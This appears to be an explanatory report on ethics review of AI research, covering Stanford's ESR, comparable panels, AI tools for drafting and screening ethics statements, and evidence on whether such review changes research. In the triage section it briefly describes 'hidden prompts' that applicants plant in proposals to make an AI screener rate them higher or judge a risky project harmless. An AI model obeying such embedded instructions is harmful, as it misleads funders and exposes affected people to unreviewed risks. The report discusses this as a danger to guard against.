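Of the four methods, only embedding an ethicist would probably reveal the advisers' behaviour within weeks, but it is also the most expensive, and 35 small projects could not each have one. Aucouturier and Grinbaum suggest matching the strictness of oversight to the level of risk, and adding AI ethics specialists to committees to stay in touch with the teams. A panel could follow that advice by embedding someone in one or two large projects and asking the others for half a page. Margaret Levi has said that the ESR's founders were also considering how to help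 researchers who discover new problems midway. This matters because a team that asks for advice has already noticed a problem.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, planned to go further. The Ada Lovelace Institute reported in 2022 that the Turing was developing a continuous review process modelled on software development, where programmers continually release and test small changes. Researchers would talk to the ethics committee while still defining the project, then return for quick reviews when they obtained open data, when they analysed it and when they published. The process would need practising researchers as reviewers, permanent specialist staff, and people with the authority to reject a project even after it had won funding.

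### Panels beyond Stanford

Stanford has encouraged others to copy the ESR. The Stanford Ethics, Society, and Technology Hub's brochure *Embedding Ethics in Learning and Innovation* (2023) describes the ESR as a model for several major technology companies and says the European Commission's ethics service was working with Stanford to learn about it. The brochure does not name the companies, so readers cannot check how closely they followed the model. Most schemes that others have described publicly use something other than grant money to make researchers take part.

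| Scheme | What researchers need from it | Who reviews | What the reviewers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's ESR | The release of a grant | Professors and some staff | Ask for commitments and advise the funder |
| Microsoft Research's ethics programme | Review of academic research on people and their data | An internal programme and its registered board | Approve, require changes or refuse, where the board's rules apply |
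| SAIL Databank, Wales | Access to linked records | Public bodies, a doctors' association and members of the public | Approve, reject or recommend changes |
| University of Exeter | Ethics approval | 11 college or discipline committees under a central one | Review research under one common framework |

Microsoft's programme, which is older than Stanford's, began in 2013, according to Microsoft Research's *Ethics Review Program & IRB*, and its board has been registered with the US government since 2017. Mary L. Gray, who chairs the programme, recalled in Research Ethics Reimagined's *Research and AI With Mary L. Gray* that several of its founders were motivated by needing ethics review to publish. The programme therefore has leverage over researchers who want to publish studies of people, but less over a team developing a chemical model with no participants.

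The programme also offers voluntary help. Microsoft Research's *Dataset Reflection Questions* (2025) prompts researchers to think about the possible impacts of using a dataset and reminds them to contact their institutional board. Other bodies have handled decisions about the company's AI more broadly. Eric Horvitz, then a senior researcher at Microsoft, founded the Aether committee with the company's president in 2016, according to his website. Aether helped to develop a review of sensitive uses of the company's AI. The research programme, as Bernstein and colleagues describe it, considers how research affects communities and societies as well as the people in a study. At Stanford, those wider effects are the responsibility of the panel, not the board.

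Outsiders find company ethics committees hard to judge. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that many keep their processes and decisions private to protect trade secrets, and make outside experts sign strict confidentiality agreements. In extreme cases, this secrecy has made university partners suspicious. The institute also could not easily verify companies' accounts of their own reviews, so the published descriptions may make the reviews look better than they are.

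SAIL Databank has the most control over researchers, without having to pay them. It stores more than 30 billion anonymised records on the population of Wales, which researchers analyse inside a secure system that they cannot copy data out of. A panel first asks whether a project adds to knowledge, whether it could improve health or public services, and whether the results might identify anyone. Staff check the results again before researchers can take them out to publish. SAIL therefore keeps its influence until the end of a project, whereas HAI loses most of its influence once it has paid a grant. SAIL's final check covers only whether the results could identify people, so a harmful but anonymous finding would pass.

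Exeter has considered adding a specialist group on data science and AI to its existing committees. But the university told the Ada Lovelace Institute that a group expert enough to understand the projects may not be independent of the researchers who propose them. Stanford partly solves this problem by pairing one reader from the applicant's field with one from outside it. A smaller university could borrow the in-field reader from another institution.

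## Using AI to write or review ethics statements

A panel that cannot find enough readers may be tempted to use a language model, which could get through 4,000 proposals in hours. Applicants can also ask a model to draft the whole statement, or only to list harms they might have missed. A team can cross out an impossible harm in a minute, but if a panel relies on a model that overlooks a real danger, the project may go ahead without anyone having noticed it.

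### Drafting a statement

Future Campus' opinion piece *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape* (2026) describes an Australian researcher who set aside two hours for a grant application and ended up with a nearly finished one. The researcher used PRISM, OpenAI's free writing tool, and gave it the funder's criteria, some advice on good applications, a title and an aim. The researcher then improved the draft with about twenty prompts, and admitted to "little intellectual input". With the same method, a one-page ethics statement would take a few minutes.

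Some developers sell or share tools specifically for ethics-board applications. Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, describe one that takes a short description of a study, its hypothesis, its design and the rules for who can take part. The tool searches a database of medical papers and drafts a protocol. Its developers say it can write substantial portions of an application, but nobody has independently checked this.

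Few of these tools seem to have had much training in ethics review. In a preliminary review cited by Hosseini and colleagues, Kwon and colleagues found that only four of 42 applications built on ChatGPT had specific training on ethics boards. One of the four was trained on a single approved consent form. Only five of the 42 could describe what a board does, which research it reviews and what consent normally requires.

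The general-purpose models of late 2026 are much stronger and would probably pass that test, but they would still lack information that only the team has, such as how many tutoring places the college can offer. Hosseini and colleagues also worry about errors that a board cannot easily see. If a model plays down a risk when it summarises earlier studies, the researchers may believe the summary, and the board may then approve safeguards that are too weak.

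Pasting a board application into a commercial chatbot may also expose participants. The application may name the tribal community or institution where they live or work, which the published paper would leave out to protect them. *EthicAlly* (2025) describes a prototype that gives social scientists ethics advice on their proposals, and its users must tick a box to confirm that they have removed all personal data. The drop-out team could describe its project to a model without naming the college or including any student's record.

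Funders that allow AI drafting generally hold applicants responsible for the result. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* allows the funder to reject an application, bar a researcher indefinitely or end funding when an allegation of misconduct involving generative AI proves at least partly true. These penalties should deter teams from submitting invented references or describing consultations that never happened, but they do little to stop a team from submitting an accurate statement that none of its members has thought about.

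A model given Stanford's guide could write a statement that looks very good. It would name a specific harm, add a principle and finish with a number and a date, which would avoid most of the common faults. But it might well propose the five-point fairness limit even for a college so small that chance alone could produce a bigger gap. A team that had not checked this would be promising a test it could pass or fail by luck.

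### Listing possible harms

Researchers have built several tools that suggest harms and leave the writing to people. *RiskLens* (2026) summarises four of them. AHA! generates examples of how a system's failures could affect different people. ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk categories in the EU's AI Act. BLIP collects undesirable consequences of technology from online articles. Farsight finds reports of past incidents that resemble what a developer is building. It also generates a set of uses, people affected and harms, which the developer can explore and edit.

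*BLIP* (2024) reports two studies in which computer science researchers used the tool. In the first, they listed the consequences they already knew of in their own branch of computing, searched online for others, and then used BLIP. They still found more consequences with it, and more varied ones. In the second, researchers used BLIP to look for harms relevant to their own projects, and the results were more mixed. An ethics statement can start from a list of what has gone wrong in the field, but it needs harms relevant to the project, because a panel wants to know what that project could do.

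A tool that helps a team list many possible harms also leaves the team to choose which few belong in a one-page statement. In *Farsight* (2024), 42 people listed 895 different possible harms of AI features such as an email summariser, some their own and some picked from the tool's suggestions. Three raters then scored each harm for likelihood and severity. They disagreed about one participant's fear that the summariser could leak other users' data, scoring its likelihood 3, 1 and 2 on a four-point scale.

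Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, tested AI help on teams instead of individuals. They ran ten workshops with 54 people, some with AI and some without. Some teams worked from a blank page, some used a "futures wheel", in which people start from a technology in wide use and keep asking what would happen next, and some considered the technology from the perspective of one person it affects. The teams assessed a chatbot companion and software that allocates donated kidneys.

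AI help improved the teams' assessments of the chatbot but made little difference for kidney allocation, where deep expertise matters. Stronger models may narrow that gap. The drop-out project probably falls between the two. Much of the literature on drop-out prediction covers bias and privacy, so a model should raise both. It is less likely to suggest that this college's advisers, who are short of tutoring places, will give up on the students with the highest scores.

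Participants used AI less while coming up with ideas than later, when they were grouping those ideas and planning responses, and they preferred to decide for themselves when to ask for help. Govers and colleagues therefore recommend that AI offer hints rather than solutions during the early stage, and only when a team is stuck.

Models can also invent harms. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) asked two models to each list five negative effects of its own research. One model's list included a risk the researchers had not considered, that such models produce impacts with no basis in reality. The paper also warns that people who treat a generated list as complete may stop thinking about what is missing from it.

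### What is left when a model writes the statement

Some of an ethics statement's value does not depend on who wrote it. If the drop-out team promises to publish its error rates and does so, first-generation students benefit even if a model wrote the promise. In Horizon Europe, the promise becomes part of the grant agreement either way.

The thinking behind an ethics statement is harder for AI to replace than the writing. One ESR team spent two hours imagining bad uses for its technology, but a team given a drafted page could spend only the few minutes it takes to read it. The loss would matter most later, when the project runs into something the statement did not cover. People who have spent an afternoon thinking about who could get hurt are more likely to notice, for example, when their advisers start passing over the students most in need. Hosseini and colleagues similarly warn, in discussing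 ethics boards, that researchers who outsource ethical planning may understand the ethics of their work less well.

A vague ethics statement used to be a sign that a team had not thought about harm, and panels lose that sign when teams use AI to write their statements. Speakers at a seminar described in the Research on Research Institute's *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding* said that AI improves the weakest applications but not the best, which makes it harder for reviewers to tell excellent ideas from average ones. An ethics panel would have the same difficulty if every statement named a harm and a deadline.

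The argument for using AI is that people often put little thought into ethics statements they write without it. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) found that researchers frequently used their statements without engaging with the ethics of their work. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour at an organisation with well-organised rules on responsible AI. A data scientist skipped the fairness and validation sections of a design template, and another team completed its templates after the work was over, to show clients that it had complied. People who treat the paperwork this way would lose little by having a model write it, since they weren't going to think hard about it anyway.

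Nahar and colleagues built a system that generates short, deliberately concrete, severe and surprising stories to show product teams how their own kind of product could cause harm. In one, software that schedules lift repairs gives low priority to an accessible lift because few people use it, and the lift eventually traps a disabled employee who depends on it.

They then tested the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom had no particular interest in responsible AI. Compared with practitioners who read plainer generated stories, those who read these spent ten times as long identifying harms and found five times as many new categories of harm. Earlier tests of harm-listing tools may have attracted volunteers who already cared about the subject, so this test gives better evidence on whether a model can get people who see no risk to think about harms.

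The study is good evidence for using AI to prompt people to think about harms, but it does not support using AI to draft the statement. Participants read a story and then identified harms themselves, a step that a drafted statement removes. The study also measured only time and the number of harms, so it cannot show whether anyone would have changed a research design. Stories chosen for severity and surprise could also lead a team to spend its one page on a dramatic accident when the more likely problem is that a college misses students who need help.

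It therefore makes sense for a team to write its own list first, then ask a model what is missing, and to write the commitments itself. A panel cannot easily check that a team has worked in this order, but it can ask why the limit is five points and what the team will do if the model fails. A team that had thought about these questions could answer them in a short meeting. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) reports that UKRI has included in-person verification among eight changes to how it assesses grants.

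### The European Research Council's rules for reviewers

Reviewers could save time with the same tools, but the ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (23 March 2026) says they must keep proposals confidential and must not delegate the evaluation. A model that runs on the reviewer's own computer keeps the proposal confidential, but using it to summarise the proposal or judge its merit would still delegate the evaluation, so the ERC does not allow it.

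| What a reviewer might want to do | Does the ERC allow it? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the proposal to ChatGPT | No | The company that owns the tool would receive it |
| Read a summary from a model on their own computer in place of the proposal | No | Understanding the whole proposal is the reviewer's job |
| Generate a first draft of the review and then edit it | No | Drafting a review involves judgement |
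| Ask a model whether the review misses an important point | No | Deciding what is important is also judgement |
| Turn their own bullet points into paragraphs | Sometimes | The tool must be secure and add no new judgements |
| Correct the grammar or translate the review | Yes | The reviewer must not disclose personal data or parts of the proposal |
| Search for information on the proposal's topic | Yes | The reviewer must not enter the proposal's text, and must verify the results |

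The ERC wrote these rules for the people who evaluate its proposals, and ethics experts review Horizon Europe projects separately. An ethics panel that adopted them would have a clear rule, and researchers could be sure that a person had read their statements. But the panel would also lose the most promising use of AI, which is to help panellists notice harms they have missed. A question such as "what have I overlooked?" is the kind of prompt that helped Nahar's participants. The last row of the table still allows some uses. For example, before reading the drop-out proposal closely, a panellist could search for how colleges have used such models, which would reveal nothing about the team.

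### Funders and boards that allow more

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona uses algorithms to look for immature biomedical proposals before peer review. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) explains that the algorithm only suggests removing a proposal, and a person decides. Briefly's news digest *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports that in one round the algorithms flagged 122 of 714 applications. Two human reviewers put 46 of them back, more than a third.

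In *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*, KMi, an Open University institute, describes a UKRI-funded project that will test AI on UKRI's funded and unfunded applications without putting any applicant at risk. The researchers will try using AI to screen out weak proposals, act as a third reviewer, combine reviewers' opinions and score single criteria. Stanford could run a similar test by giving a model the proposals in the ESR's records and counting how many of the issues added by panellists it finds.

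Most work on AI tools for ethics boards is still at the testing stage. In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether two OpenAI models could extract a study's aims, design, risks and benefits from Japanese research documents. They state that they want their tool to help reviewers, not to help researchers with drafting.

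Hosseini and colleagues describe another test, in which Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan gave three chatbots ten invented cases. The chatbots recognised vulnerable groups and conflicts of interest, but their risk assessments were incomplete or inconsistent. Those chatbots are now old, and newer ones should do better. Hosseini and colleagues would still have people make the final decision because it involves value judgements, and this reason applies to better models too.

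### The dispute over AI triage

CRANE, a British cyber security research network that UKRI supports, opened a call for pilot projects in June 2026 with about £580,000 to award. CRANE (2026) told applicants that it might use AI "in initial assessment", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that the award panel would decide the final ranking. Applicants had to cover ethical issues and dual-use risks, and responsible research was one of seven assessment criteria.

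In September it emerged that AI had rejected half of the applications before any person saw them (Times Higher Education, *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm*, 2026). The call's wording had not prepared applicants for this. A panel that ranks only the proposals a model has passed on still makes the final ranking, but it has no say over the other half. Academics protested, and on 5 October *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that CRANE would reassess every application.

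The dispute was about which projects to fund, which is not what an ethics panel decides. When a language model screens funding proposals, peer reviewers can still catch a weak proposal that gets through, but they never see a good one that the model has removed. In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, Chandan G. (2026) found that a language model screening proposals for a national programme excluded more than half of those that the committee chose.

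When a model triages proposals for ethics review, the more dangerous error is marking a risky project as safe, which would also be harder to discover than the opposite error. Unlike CRANE's rejected applicants, a team whose proposal passes without questions has no reason to complain, and the students or patients the project might harm have never heard of it. Some applicants may try to cause this error. According to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *The European Commission has updated its Living Guidelines*, the Commission's guidelines now warn funders about "hidden prompts", small instructions in an application that can lead an AI system to rate it more highly. The same technique could make a project look harmless.

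A panel can avoid much of this danger by using a model only to add proposals to those the professors review. Suppose staff read 400 proposals and pass 200 to the professors. A model could then check the other 200 and flag 20 that the staff may have misjudged. If two professors read each of these, they would have 40 more readings to do. If the model was wrong about all 20, the panel would have wasted some time, but at least one person would still have read every proposal.

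## Whether the statements and reviews change research

Funders ask for ethics statements early, while a team can still change its plans, but few studies have checked whether teams do. The most direct evidence comes from Stanford's ESR, where 58% of the researchers who answered a survey after its first year said the process had influenced their project's design.

### The ESR survey and interviews

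Bernstein and colleagues sent the survey to the lead researchers of the 35 seed grants but not to the teams with the six large grants, even though the panel had asked all six teams to respond to its comments. Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered.

The preprint and the journal version report the same main percentages, but neither gives the number of people behind each one. Bernstein and colleagues added 95% confidence intervals to the journal version, which show roughly how far chance could have moved a result. The intervals are 37% to 77% for the share of researchers who reported an influence and 87% to 100% for the share willing to submit again. These intervals fit a total of 26 respondents, so a few projects probably sent more than one answer. The table shows the counts that match the published percentages.

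| Survey answer | Published figure | Likely count |
|---|---|---|
| The process influenced the project's design | 58% | 15 of 26 |
| The same, among researchers who had to respond to the panel | 67% | 4 of 6 |
| Would submit to the ESR again | 100% | 26 of 26 |
| Would do so only if required, among researchers whose projects passed at once | 37% | 7 of 19 |

The two smaller groups add up to 25, so one person is unaccounted for. The 67% is weak evidence, because if one of those four people had answered differently, it would have been 50%, which is below the overall result.

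The confidence intervals also don't account for the 12 projects that did not answer. Researchers who felt that the ESR had made no difference may have been less likely to fill in a survey about it. If each of these projects had sent one answer and all had said "no", the share reporting an influence would have fallen to 15 of 38, or 39%. If all had said "yes", it would have risen to 71%.

The interviews clarify what "influenced" meant. Between December 2020 and February 2021, interviewers spoke with 16 people from 15 of the projects for 30 to 60 minutes each. Four could name a concrete change they had made. One had changed how the team worked with local experts, and another had changed the project's approach to privacy and misuse. Bernstein and colleagues describe an engineer as having changed the project's guiding question, but the engineer said "we might flip our whole research approach"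 to put privacy first.

Another six people expected the ESR to affect their projects but could not yet name a change because the projects had barely begun. Five said it had changed nothing. The last person said it could have changed something if the panel's comments had come earlier.

Of the 16 people interviewed, four (25%) had made a change and six more expected to. Together they make up 63%, which is close to the survey's 58%, so the survey figure probably includes many researchers who intended to make a change but had not yet done so.

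More of them said the ESR had made them think. Eight had become aware of new issues, and six had thought harder about issues they already knew. One psychologist had not realised that the AI side of a project could raise ethical questions, and discussed them with a co-lead because the statement was compulsory. Such conversations may affect their later research, but nobody has followed these researchers to find out.

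### Why the survey cannot settle the question

The study had no comparison group and did not record what the researchers thought about ethics before they encountered the ESR. The drop-out team might have published separate error rates for low-income students anyway, because a journal referee would probably have asked for them, but the team could still honestly credit the ESR in a survey. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that their results could understate the scheme's effect or reflect attitudes the researchers already had.

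They also report that a few people applied for the grant partly because of the ethics review, and these people would naturally speak well of it. But most of the group were not especially interested in ethics. Only two mentioned an earlier structured ethics review, and only three of those interviewed described ethical issues in their work beyond an institutional review board's concerns.

All of the evidence about changed designs comes from researchers' own accounts. To encourage honesty, the ESR used interviewers from outside its own faculty and HAI's, and promised not to publish names. But the interviewers told people that a report would go to HAI's executive committee, so anyone hoping to win another HAI grant had a reason to speak favorably of the process.

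The evaluation was not independent either, because the ESR's founders co-wrote it. Two staff members from Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, described in a Stanford University interview as "key players", are also co-authors. Such overlap is common for a new scheme and does not mean the results are wrong, but no outside group has repeated the study.

The seed grants lasted a year, so most of the first teams' commitments must have come due long ago. The ESR has not published any check on whether the teams kept them. Stanford HAI told the NSF in 2024 that the process was influencing both researchers' current work and their "future endeavors". As support, it gave the number of researchers who had taken part, more than 250, but no new survey or count of commitments kept.

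Some of the ESR's leaders expect better evidence from other schemes than the ESR has produced. In *Looking Beyond the IRB*, Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) argue against giving institutional boards more to do, partly because there is still no strong evidence that complying with the boards protects participants. The same objection applies to the ESR, since there is no evidence that it has protected anybody outside a study. Bernstein, Levi and Waeiss took part in a meeting that called for more experiments with new institutions, each with a rigorous evaluation. The meeting's summary, CASBS's *How to develop new institutional arrangements to help researchers*, cites the ESR's evaluation as an example to follow. That evaluation is a reasonable first step, but a rigorous one would also need a comparison group and a check on what the researchers went on to do.

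### Earlier requirements for grant applicants

Funders have asked similar questions for much longer than Stanford, with discouraging results. In the closest case, a pilot by Britain's EPSRC, nanoscience applicants had to submit a risk register with their proposals, listing any environmental, health, societal or other impacts their work might have, along with any ethical concerns. Owen and Goldberg's study of the pilot, as summarised by Prunkl and colleagues, found that very few applicants mentioned the environment and none mentioned future effects on society. Most listed fairly minor risks, such as laboratory accidents.

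In interviews, these applicants said nobody had told them which methods to use for assessing impacts, and some felt "out of their depth". The applicants who had considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines. Prunkl and colleagues do not say how many people applied, so it is hard to know how many "very few" was.

The pilot had the ESR's main advantage, because researchers had to answer before they received any money, but asking early was not enough. The ESR's first applicants did better, with ten of the 35 statements covering harms to society. One likely reason is that Stanford's form included prompts and examples. But AI's harms were also widely reported by 2020, so these applicants may have known more about what could go wrong.

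UKRI now puts the question to every applicant in its main form. In its framework, EPSRC tells researchers to anticipate, reflect, engage and act. UKRI also dropped the separate "Pathways to Impact" section of its application form because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project itself. That change addresses the risk that researchers will treat a separate document as an afterthought. Nobody seems to have tested whether answers have improved since the pilot.

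Prunkl and colleagues report that some American scientists like that the NSF's broader impacts section makes them think about the effects of their work, while others find it inappropriate, confusing or burdensome. Critics have repeatedly complained that the statements are poor and lack substance. Researchers also disagree about whether scientific peers are the right people to judge effects on society. Prunkl and colleagues give no sample sizes for these studies either.

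The American studies show little about how well researchers identify harm, because the NSF mostly asks about benefits. A team studying drop-out that followed the instructions would write about the students who stayed and graduated, and would not be at fault for leaving out the college that rejects applicants. In December 2024, when AERA (2024), an association of education researchers, submitted its comments, the NSF was still consulting on its plan to consider harm as well.

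### Impact statements at AI conferences

In early 2020, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in AI, began requiring every paper to include a section on its broader impacts, good and bad. Researchers submitting very theoretical papers could write that the section did not apply. Reviewers checked whether the section was adequate, but the conference would not reject a paper because of the section alone.

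The conference sent papers with strong technical reviews and an ethical concern to a pool of ethics advisers. Prunkl and colleagues report that there were only 13 such papers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed a problematic dataset. Almost no other submissions faced consequences because of their statements.

Several groups have since read the statements and found that authors varied in how they discussed harms and limitations, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026). The more recent study of AI music papers suggests that shallow ethics statements are still common. Prunkl and colleagues had predicted some of this, warning that short statements could make a technology's effects seem easy to foresee and give readers a false sense of security when authors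 left out important risks.

NeurIPS introduced ethics guidelines in 2021, and that year it rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted several others with conditions. Authors now also complete a checklist. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review, and the organisers screened 190 flagged papers for the 2023 conference. Conferences have therefore come to rely less on authors and more on reviewers to raise ethical concerns.

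### What authors did after an ethics flag

Most studies of impact statements cover only what authors wrote, but Nishi and colleagues compared papers before and after a reviewer raised an ethical concern. They could do this because ICLR publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers.

Researchers collected 47,893 submissions to a conference and found 2,498 with an ethics flag, of which 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. They then searched for later versions of these 1,857 papers, which was difficult because authors often change the title, abstract or list of co-authors. They checked the likely matches by hand and kept 446. For each one, they compared the part the reviewer had objected to with the same part of the new version.

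In 217 cases (49%), the authors had done nothing visible about the concern. In another 153 (34%), they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a paragraph on limitations. They had changed their methods or procedures in only 76 papers (17%), for example by removing identifying information, restricting access to their data or adding a safety test.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. In most cases only one reviewer out of three to five had raised the ethical concern, so the next conference's reviewers could easily miss it. The researchers invited authors from all 25 papers to an interview, but only three accepted. One described peer review as "mostly to filter out papers", and another compared it to a coin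 flip.

The 17% could be too low, because Nishi and colleagues could not count authors who abandoned a project after a flag, which would be the biggest change of all. It could also be too high. They did not follow papers without a flag, so they cannot tell how many authors would have added a safety test anyway. A new version can also mention a safeguard that was already in place before the review, as happened in six of the 25 cases they read closely. Someone comparing only the two versions might think that a team had introduced consent forms when it had only started to mention them.

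### Whether conference results apply to grants

Conferences ask for ethics statements only when the research is finished, so these studies do not show whether statements written earlier would work. A study published at a computer networking conference in 2015 tested which websites were censored by using the browsers of thousands of people around the world without their knowledge. The conference committee could not undo this, and after long debate it published the paper with a note at the top about the ethical problem. A panel reviewing the proposal could have asked the team to get consent first.

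Ethics reviews done before research starts sometimes change it. *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (2026), a paper on ethics approval in data visualisation research, cites a study in which institutional boards made a clinical trial change its logistics and consent forms. It also reports that an ethics review once forced its authors to run a study of graphic content in person instead of online. However, the paper notes that different committees often ask for different changes and are unlikely to notice flaws in study design. These were institutional boards with the power to withhold approval, so an ethics panel that only advises may have less effect.

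A conference reviewer mainly judges the technical work, and authors can dismiss an ethical objection as a misunderstanding by someone outside their speciality. One author told Nishi and colleagues that the reviewers had fixed on a particular aspect "instead of seeing a larger picture". The two ESR panellists read the proposal specifically for possible harm, and one of them knows the field. This should make their comments more convincing, although not every Stanford researcher found them convincing.

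Timing and readers are both reasons to expect more from grant panels than from conferences, but the difference in stakes is a less encouraging comparison. A Stanford team that wants its grant has to satisfy the panel, while rejected authors can take their paper to another conference. However, the authors in the ICLR study stopped honouring their concessions once the reviewers had no more influence over them, and the ESR loses much of its influence when HAI releases the money. A team could then drop a promise without outsiders noticing, because its ethics statement, unlike a conference paper's reviews, is not public.

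In the European system, researchers' promises become part of the grant agreement. If contracts make a difference, European teams should keep more of their promises than Stanford teams do, but no study has compared them.

### A better test

The ESR could start by checking whether past projects carried out the mitigations they promised. According to Stanford HAI, its staff already record the mitigations in every proposal, so they have a list to check against. Only the ESR can do this for most projects, because Bernstein and colleagues withheld the details that would identify them. The table shows how the check could work for the three published cases and the invented drop-out project.

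| Project | Commitment | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| AI tutors | Test the system with diverse groups of students | Separate results for each group in the papers |
| Satellite models | Test the models worldwide, with a focus on Africa | Accuracy figures by region |
| Stress sensor | Explain the privacy features in every paper | The explanation, in every paper and not only the first |
| Student drop-out | Do not license the model if the gap between groups exceeds five points | The published gap, and whether any college has a licence |

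Two people from another university could read the papers separately and mark each promise as kept, partly kept or dropped. They would have to ask the team about anything papers do not normally mention, such as a licence. A team might have a good reason for dropping a promise, such as abandoning the part of the project that caused the risk. Dawson and colleagues have argued for adding this kind of review after research is finished, and it would cost far less than a new panel.

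This check would show whether researchers keep their word, but not whether the panel made them do anything they had not already planned. To find that out, the ESR could send each proposal to two panels that work separately, then draw lots to decide which panel's comments the team receives. Every team would still get a full review.

Suppose one panel comments that advisers might lose their jobs because of the drop-out team's project, and the other warns about lenders. The team sees only the comment about lenders. Two years later, independent readers who don't know which comment the team received check whether it has acted on either risk. Across many projects, the rate at which teams act on risks they weren't told about shows how often researchers deal with a problem on their own. If teams acted on 20% of those risks and 40% of the ones they were told about, the panel's effect would be 20 percentage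 points.

The readers could use the categories from the ICLR study, which separate changes in wording from changes in method. They should also compare the paper with the original proposal, so they don't credit the panel with a safeguard the proposal already included.

The two panels would also show how often different panellists notice the same kinds of risk, which Bernstein and colleagues wanted someone to study.

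When two panels review the same proposal as an experiment, one might spot a serious danger that the other missed, and it would be wrong to hide this from the proposal's team. A chair who is on neither panel could read both sets of comments and pass on any serious risks, and the researchers running the experiment would leave those risks out of the comparison.

The other difficulty is that the study would need roughly 80 risks of each kind to have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 40%. In the first year, 26 of 35 projects had a new risk. At that rate, counting one risk per project, it would take about 108 projects, or three years of seed grants, to collect 80. It would take longer in practice, because a risk that both panels raised could not be used. Several universities could do it faster together. At Stanford, the second panel would add about 70 readings a year.

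Even this study would miss part of the effect, because all the teams would have written an ethics statement. Most of the researchers who credited the ESR with influencing their design had never had to respond to the panel, so writing the statement may have mattered as much as the panel's comments. A funder that is about to introduce ethics statements could test this by randomly choosing some grant programmes to require them a year early, then comparing projects in those programmes with projects in the rest. It has to plan this before the requirement begins, because afterwards all applicants will write a statement.
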